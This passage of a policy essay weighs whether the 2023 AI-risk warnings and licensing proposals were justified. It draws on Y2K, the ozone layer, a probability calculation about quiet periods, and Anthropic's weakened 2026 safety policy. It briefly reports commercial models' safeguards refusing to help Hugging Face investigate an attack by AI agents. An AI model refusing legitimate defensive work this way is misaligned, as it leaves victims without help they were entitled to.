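- They expected slow economic effects. In May 2026, they could point to average growth and US unemployment below 5%, although a year is too short to confirm a forecast about decades.

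They also expected AI to far outperform people on relatively few real-world cognitive tasks. They allowed for exceptions, but within 18 months AI was solving hundreds of important open problems in mathematics. They wrote that bioterrorism was no more an AI risk than an internet risk, because information about weapons is already online. The trials with beginners suggest that they were wrong about knowledge but closer to right about laboratory work.

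Narayanan and Kapoor thought AI tools for finding software flaws would tend to favour defenders. That has been true of the largest software makers but not of many of their customers. In their May 2026 essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they accepted that AI might upset the balance between attackers and defenders for a time, putting schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk. They also accepted that restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run. Narayanan had judged in slides titled *AI as Normal Technology* that society was "on track" to deal with catastrophic risks, but in the 2026 essay they called governments' record on resilience underwhelming.

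Two of their predictions remain unresolved: that AI would not meaningfully beat trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Both are hard to test fairly. In one test of persuasion, for example, participants risked only a £20 bonus, which they could give to charity.

Their 2026 essay also warned that governments would end up taking more drastic action if they neglected resilience. In June, the US government suspended access to two of Anthropic's models. It also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*.

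### Which models the early proposals would have covered

The number of harmless models a law would have covered depends on the proposal. The open letter of March 2023 called for a pause in training, while two other proposals from 2023 and 2024 would have required licences or permits.

In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework for a law. The text from the Office of Senator Blumenthal gives GPT-4 as an example of a model whose developer would have to register with an independent body. To get a licence, the developer would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before release, governing data and reporting incidents. The body could also audit applicants. According to WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023), this meant that only licensed companies could work on such models.

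The Center for AI Policy (2023), an advocacy group in Washington, proposed a federal authority that would license frontier AI development and monitor the hardware. One of its draft criteria, training on more than a trillion tokens, would have covered nearly all of Meta's Llama models, and the group dropped it after critics pointed this out. Zvi (2024), in *RTFB*, reviewed the full model bill the group published in April 2024. Under the bill, any model trained with at least 10^24 FLOP would need monthly testing for new capabilities. Models at or near the frontier would need separate permits for hardware, training, possession of the weights and deployment.

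The table applies these rules to models released later and includes Biden's executive order as an example of a lighter duty.

| Proposal | Released models it would have covered | What it would have required |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | None released during the six months; it would have stopped work on later ones | Stop training for at least six months |
| Blumenthal–Hawley, September 2023 | GPT-4 and, by the same standard, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1, DeepSeek-R1 and later leading models | A licence, with testing, audits and incident reports |
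| Executive order, October 2023 | Probably Grok-3, and some larger models since, had it stayed in force | Reports to the government |
| Center for AI Policy, April 2024 | Permits for models near the frontier, such as o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Opus 4; existing systems such as GPT-4 exempt | Monthly tests above 10^24 FLOP; four kinds of permit near the frontier |

The senators' framework fits the critics' argument best. It named GPT-4, which had been public for six months without showing severe dangers, and it came two months after Anderljung and colleagues warned that licensing existing systems might be excessive. The Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* nevertheless endorsed licences for models like GPT-4.

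The argument is much weaker against California's SB 1047 because, by Epoch AI's estimates, the bill's compute threshold would have excluded every model released before 2025.

The lower threshold in the Center for AI Policy's bill would have covered DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2.5, which neither the American nor the European threshold covered. But at 2024 prices, the computing for a training run at that lower threshold, 10^24 FLOP, cost only about $700,000, so many small companies would have had to test their models every month. An American law would also have had little power over the two models' Chinese developers.

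American developers of open-weight models would have struggled to get permits. When deciding whether to grant a permit for a model's weights, officials would have considered whether the holder knew its customers' identities and limited access to people with permits. Developers can't do either after putting the weights online for anyone to download. The bill would therefore have come close to banning the open release of models near the frontier.

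### Light duties and heavy ones

The critics' argument applies mostly to rules that let officials block a model. Reporting on a harmless model wastes some staff time, but a licensing requirement can delay the model or keep it off the market. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves support transparency requirements, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, which they think would help however AI turns out. In 2026 they described voluntary pre-release testing as a fairly mild intervention.

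Most conditions in the Blumenthal–Hawley framework were light duties too. The EU and California later required several of them, such as risk management and incident reporting, without making developers get permission.

Nobody seems to have published measurements of what it costs to comply with a frontier AI law. California's law had been in force for only 11 months by December 2026, and the leading companies were already doing much of what it required, so it would be hard to tell which expenses the law had caused.

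A made-up example suggests why delay matters more than paperwork. Suppose a company has revenue of $40 billion a year and a new model would raise that by 10%. Waiting three months for a licence would cost it $1 billion in revenue, 500 times the cost of a $2 million safety evaluation. Its customers would also wait three months for the model, though some of that revenue would go to competitors.

### What licences might have cost

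*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes the usual objection to regulating models, that licences and technical standards leave developers less freedom to experiment. It proposes regulating large AI developers as companies instead. That would spare start-ups, but a large company would still face delays if it needed approval for each release.

Licensing might also concentrate power. If only a few companies can offer advanced models, many products will depend on the same ones, and a single flaw could affect them all. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to the computer worms of the 2000s, which spread widely because so many people used Windows. They add that only researchers inside those companies would have the access needed to study the best models' safety. Anderljung and colleagues accept that regulation can strengthen established companies,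 and suggest subsidies to help smaller developers comply.

Much would have depended on how officials used their discretion. The Center for AI Policy's bill would have required them to score each application, partly on the applicant's reputation and resources. Zvi, who saw good reasons for most of the bill's requirements, worried that this would let officials favour insiders, shut out newcomers or refuse someone they disliked. Microsoft's president praised the Blumenthal–Hawley framework, which fits the suspicion that large companies expected to do well under licensing, though he may also have thought it was good policy.

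Early rules can also rest on wrong guesses about the technology. The Center for AI Policy's bill counted the compute in a model's "final training run", a natural measure when pretraining made up nearly all of training. Five months later, OpenAI released its first reasoning model. If officials had counted only the last stage of training, the total for DeepSeek's R1 would have been roughly 0.7 × 10^24 FLOP, below the bill's threshold. Fixed definitions can also have the opposite problem, since they eventually cover models far behind the state of the art, as CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* notes.

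### Warnings that seem false

Early warnings can also make the people who give them less credible. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, argued that advocates had damaged their cause by seeking binding rules before most of the dangerous capabilities existed. They usually hedged their claims carefully, but officials in short meetings remembered the frightening scenarios without the hedges. In his example, some officials came away thinking the danger of AI-designed pathogens was more urgent than it was, and they trusted the advocates less when studies found little risk from the AI of the time.

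Leicht cites no survey and names no official, so the size of the effect is unknown. His account is still plausible, because Blumenthal had already overlooked such hedges at the July 2023 hearing.

The officials' disappointment was premature, though. Leicht's essay appeared more than seven months before the period Amodei had forecast for biology, and Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards before that period began.

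Early rules are also hard to defend politically, because companies pay for them at once while the benefits come later, if at all. Leicht thought the fight over SB 1047 had left an organised opposition that would act faster next time. He would have concentrated on government testing bodies, such as the British and American AI safety institutes, which gain expertise while provoking less opposition.

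He acknowledged that his advice depends on danger growing gradually enough for governments to react. Events in 2026 partly supported him, since Claude Mythos Preview was a clear warning before any catastrophe. But OpenAI's "Critical" rating came five months later, which was too little time to write even a modest law.

### Replies to the critics

Anderljung and colleagues had tried to limit the burden on harmless models. Under their scheme, a model very unlikely to pose severe risks would face no extra restrictions. If testers found no severe risk but remained uncertain, the developer would keep the weights away from high-risk parties and monitor the model closely. Officials could remove these restrictions if no clear evidence of severe risk emerged over a period such as 12 months. If officials had placed GPT-4 in the uncertain group and counted 12 months from its release, they could have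 lifted its restrictions by March 2024.

This would have been a modest burden for companies that keep their weights private, but a much heavier one for open-weight developers, who can't keep a model away from dangerous people once anyone can download it. They would have had to wait a year to release a model whose safety was uncertain, and by 2026 rivals usually matched a new model in less time than that. A year without known misuse is also weak evidence of safety if nobody is in a position to notice misuse.

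Developers also cannot count on officials to loosen restrictions. The Center for AI Policy's bill called for a yearly review of whether its thresholds were adequate. Zvi objected that the review should also cover whether they were still necessary.

Defenders of early rules also argue that regulators need practice on harmless models before dangerous ones arrive. The lack of preparation in 2026 supports them. By then, Anthropic was calling for government testing modelled on aviation safety, and OpenAI had published a plan for federal rules. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that most of what OpenAI's plan relied on did not yet exist, including measurement methods and organisations able to assess models.

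But regulators can get this practice without issuing licences. AISI became one of the best judges of AI hacking through access that companies gave it voluntarily. A company with something to hide can refuse such access, which is a good reason to make testing compulsory. That risk does little to justify requiring licences in 2023, when the tests were too crude to show which models deserved them.

The defenders' most basic reply is that nobody knew in 2023 which models would be harmless, so it is outcome bias to call the rules foolish because nothing happened. This is a good answer for models that did not yet exist, but it is less convincing for GPT-4, which millions of people were already using when the senators proposed licences. The same argument could also justify restricting a model forever, because no test can prove that a model is harmless.

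Narayanan and Kapoor go further and reject estimates of AI risk as a basis for policy. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of past crashes, but nobody has comparable records for AI catastrophes, and forecasters' estimates often differ by a factor of ten or more. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government should not restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. But a government that leaves models unlicensed also relies on a disputed belief, that the danger is small, and the people who would suffer if it were wrong have not agreed to take that risk.

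## Whether the warnings changed the outcome they predicted

No known AI catastrophe had occurred by December 2026, and critics of the 2023 warnings can count that in their favour. But companies and governments reacted to the warnings, which may be one reason no catastrophe occurred. A warning is self-negating if it prompts action that prevents what it predicted, which makes it look false afterwards.

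The sociologist Robert Merton described predictions that prevent themselves from coming true in 1936, and later called them "suicidal prophecies". One of his examples was Karl Marx's prediction that wealth would become more concentrated and workers poorer. He argued that socialist preaching encouraged workers to form unions, which slowed the process Marx had predicted. The science fiction writer David Brin suggests in *The Self-Preventing Prophecy* that George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* had a similar effect by making millions of readers wary of Big Brother.

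Both claims are hard to check because many other things affect wages and governments. Anyone who credits a warning with preventing a disaster has to show that the danger was real, that people acted because of the warning, and that their action worked.

### The year 2000 bug

Many old computer programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. In 1992, a 104-year-old American was invited to join a class of four-year-olds because her birth year was recorded as "88" (Thomas, 2017, *What Really Happened in Y2K?*). People feared that banks, power stations and hospitals would fail at once on 1 January 2000. The United States spent an estimated $100 billion on preparations. Hundreds of faults appeared after the date change, but none caused serious disruption.

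*Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, called the Y2K spending necessary. The Australian economist Quiggin (2005) concluded in *The Y2K scare* that most of the money spent specifically on the bug was wasted. His best evidence was that those who did little to prepare had few problems. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and many schools and small businesses had not prepared.

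Defenders of the repairs reply that these places were better protected than they seemed. Automated tools had cut the cost of repairing a line of code from a dollar or two in 1996 to a few cents, according to the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), so late starters could do the same work for much less. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* adds that patches distributed worldwide protected people who had not prepared. The £1.6 million often quoted as Italy's spending covered only the running costs of its coordinating body, according to Computer Weekly's *Was Y2K a costly non-event?*.

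Quiggin answered that if the danger lay in huge numbers of separate devices that somebody had to check one by one, other countries' knowledge could not have removed it. He also argued that if it was so easy to benefit from other countries' work, Australia should have done so too.

Tests on unrepaired systems are more informative than this argument about Italy. In 1997, Chrysler set the clocks at one of its factories to 31 December 1999. The security system shut down, nobody could get in or out, and the machines that recorded working hours stopped. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found date problems in about three. Forecasters had expected 2% to 3% of the chips built into equipment to fail, but by late 1999 tests suggested a rate of 0.001%.

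The Y2K bug was real, and repairs to large payroll and financial systems probably prevented many problems, but the fear of general collapse was mistaken. The senators defended the spending based on what they knew in 1998 and early 1999, which is a fair standard. Quiggin's criticism is harder to answer for the second half of 1999, because consultants had predicted that 35% of failures would come that year and no critical system had failed by then.

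Quiggin wrote in *Y2K*, 25 years later, that hardly anyone had changed their mind. Governments never seriously compared the costs of the repairs with their benefits, and by then it was too late to collect much of the evidence.

### The ozone layer

The case that a danger was averted is much stronger for the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would release chlorine high in the atmosphere and destroy ozone. Manufacturers disputed this for years. In 1985, British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut production of the gases. Atmospheric levels of the gases later fell, and the ozone layer has begun to recover.

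The ozone case has no equivalent of Italy, because all countries share one atmosphere. But scientists measured the damage before the treaty took effect. On flights over Antarctica in 1987, they found that ozone was low where a reactive form of chlorine was high. In 2009, a team led by Paul Newman of NASA simulated a world without the treaty and found that two-thirds of the ozone layer would have been gone by 2065. Nobody can observe that world, but the simulation used chemistry that scientists had confirmed by measurement.

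The AI warnings of 2023 were not based on any such measured damage. In that respect they were more like the warnings about the year 2000 computer bug, although AI has no fixed date after which people can stop worrying.

### What followed the warnings without a law

The table lists the main voluntary responses. It draws partly on Kraus and on *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI.

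| Response | What it changed | Evidence that it prevented harm |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Seven companies promised safety testing; the G7 countries' code of conduct for AI developers drew heavily on the promises | No known case |
| Company safety policies, from September 2023 | Anthropic published the first, and 11 other companies adopted similar ones | Filters blocked some worrying requests; no attack known to have been stopped |
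| British and American institutes, 2023 | Governments gained staff who could test leading models | Found weaknesses that companies then fixed |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Companies promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks within limits they had set | No known case of a company stopping a model because of this promise |
| Testing before release | OpenAI fixed seven universal jailbreaks in ChatGPT agent | Made misuse harder, but nobody knows whether attackers would have found the same jailbreaks |

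Company policies are the most likely to have changed what developers did. Anthropic (2026) says its policy led it to develop better filters for dangerous content, which it needed for its ASL-3 protections. This is the company's own assessment, but it is plausible because the policy made those protections a condition of release.

It is less clear how much of this the warnings caused. In early 2023, before the summer's Senate hearings, Britain announced £100 million for the team that became its AI Safety Institute, and the success of ChatGPT might have been reason enough to fund it. Companies also have commercial reasons to stop customers from using their products to commit crimes.

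Safeguards can also do harm. When AI agents attacked Hugging Face in 2026, the company tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an attacker from a victim investigating an attack. Hugging Face used the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 instead, according to a statement quoted by the blogger henryaj in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*.

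### How little a quiet period proves

A calculation with hypothetical figures shows why the lack of a disaster settles so little. Suppose that in 2023 you thought the warning was equally likely to be right or wrong. If it was right, there was a 30% chance of a disaster by now without safeguards, and safeguards cut this to 6%. If it was wrong, there was no chance of a disaster. Call the chance of disaster under a correct warning d. After a period with no disaster, the probability that the warning was wrong is

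0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − d)) = 1 / (2 − d)

With safeguards, d is 0.06 and the probability rises from 50% to about 52%. Without them, d is 0.30 and the probability rises to about 59%. On these figures, the absence of incidents would have been fairly weak evidence even if there had been no safeguards.

The same figures also offer little support to defenders of the warnings. Of 100 hypothetical worlds in which the warning was right, 70 would avoid disaster by luck without safeguards. With safeguards, 94 would avoid it, so the safeguards would prevent disaster in 24. Someone in one of those 94 worlds should therefore think it about 74% likely that disaster would have been avoided even without safeguards.

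More time would help, but slowly. If the risk stayed the same in each period, you would need 36 quiet periods in a row to be 90% confident that the warning was wrong, or seven if there were no safeguards. In practice the risk would change, because the models and the safeguards keep changing.

In this calculation, a quiet period counts little against a warning only because the warning was modest. If someone had predicted a 90% chance of disaster by now despite the safeguards, one quiet period would raise the probability that they were wrong from 50% to 91%. None of the main 2023 texts made a claim that strong.

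### Observations that would count against the warnings

This way of thinking can excuse almost any failed warning, because whoever gave it can always say that the precautions worked. Quiggin noticed that officials who recommended full repairs before 2000 took little personal risk, since they could credit the repairs if nothing went wrong, while officials who recommended waiting would have been blamed for any serious failure. AI companies that warn about their own models have a similar advantage.

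To be fair to the critics, we need evidence other than the absence of disaster. Open-weight models can provide it, as Italy did in the argument about Y2K, because no company's safeguards can explain why nobody has used them to cause a catastrophe. Kimi K2.5, which is roughly as capable overall as Claude Opus 4, had been available for about ten months by December 2026.

This is some evidence against the more alarming warnings, and it will be stronger if the pattern holds for several more years. But other people's precautions also reduce the harm from open-weight models, just as they may have protected Italy. When a software company fixes a flaw that a closed model found, it also protects its customers from attackers who use open models.

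Tests with the safeguards off serve the same purpose as Chrysler's test with its clocks. They have confirmed much of the warning about hacking, but Active Site's trial did not show that AI helps beginners complete laboratory work. The same result in a large trial of 2026 models would be strong evidence against the fear that AI can enable a novice to make a weapon.

Records of blocked misuse could help too. To show that a safeguard prevented an attack, a company would need a case in which somebody intended harm, needed the model's help and gave up after the model refused. No public case seems to meet this standard, and the blocked chikungunya request meets none of the three conditions. Companies may have stopped people without knowing, since they rarely learn what a user does after a refusal. But if years of careful monitoring found hardly anyone trying to misuse a model for mass harm, that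 would suggest the threat was smaller than people feared.

### Whether the warnings sped up the race

Merton is better known for the opposite idea, the self-fulfilling prophecy. If depositors believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money, and the bank fails even if it was sound. Warnings about AI might have worked similarly, by convincing companies and governments that the technology was too powerful to leave to their rivals.

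henryaj argues that people worried about AI did a lot to create what they feared. Amodei and the researcher Paul Christiano helped invent the method of training models on human feedback, which they meant as a safety technique but which also made chatbots useful. People in the same circle worked out the scaling laws, which made it less risky to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model. According to an account by the journalist Karen Hao that he quotes, Amodei wanted to use all ten thousand chips in a new supercomputer to train a single language model at OpenAI, while many colleagues doubted it would work.

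henryaj concedes that all this might have happened anyway. It also happened years before 2023. His examples are good evidence that worried researchers sped up AI by building it, but they say little about the effect of warning the public and the Senate.

The timing suggests that ChatGPT drove competition in AI more than the warnings did. Microsoft announced an investment in OpenAI, reportedly $10 billion, in January 2023, two months before the letter calling for a pause. Google's management had already declared a "code red". Elon Musk signed the letter and founded an AI company the same year, so the letter did not hold him back, but he had many other reasons to compete.

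Warnings may have had more influence on governments. Kraus recounts that in late 2024 a US commission on relations with China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AI that would outdo the sharpest human minds at every task. People who want to build such a system and people who fear it both believe it is possible. But talk of a race also grew because of commercial success and the release of DeepSeek-R1, which one influential Trump donor called AI's "Sputnik moment". The warnings plausibly contributed, but nobody seems to have separated their effect from those of the other causes.

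### Promises that weakened

Precautions work only while people maintain them, and voluntary ones are easy to drop. In 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and took on the task of guarding American technology against burdensome foreign rules. Both bodies still tested leading models for dangerous abilities in 2026, so the new names mattered less than they first seemed to.

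Anthropic made a more important change on 24 February 2026, when it published the third version of its safety policy. It dropped its earlier promise to pause the development and release of a model if it could not put the required safeguards in place. The new version separates the safeguards Anthropic will maintain whatever its competitors do from those it only recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic moved protection against the theft of models by hostile states to the second group.

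Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would take the lead. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders thought the company had broken its word, and some concluded that no laboratory's safety promises were worth anything.

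The promise was always weaker than many people believed. The first version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, and the second let it do so if a competitor was about to reach a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund already doubted that the company would ever pause. They add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a halt.

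Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard. It also promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, along with a list of non-binding safety goals. In April, Anthropic clarified in the policy's change log (Anthropic, 2023) that it remained free to pause if it saw fit. The February change cannot have made the models of 2025 more dangerous, but it gives outsiders less reason to expect strong safeguards on later ones. Other companies modelled their policies on Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund worry that these companies will weaken theirs without matching its openness.

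In 2023, Anthropic hoped that reaching a dangerous threshold would give it evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. It found that the thresholds were too ambiguous for that and that the US government had become more interested in competition. Its policy did help shape the later transparency laws, but none of them requires a developer to pause. Williams and Freund argue that if Anthropic believes no company can realistically stop alone, it should push harder for rules that bind every company.
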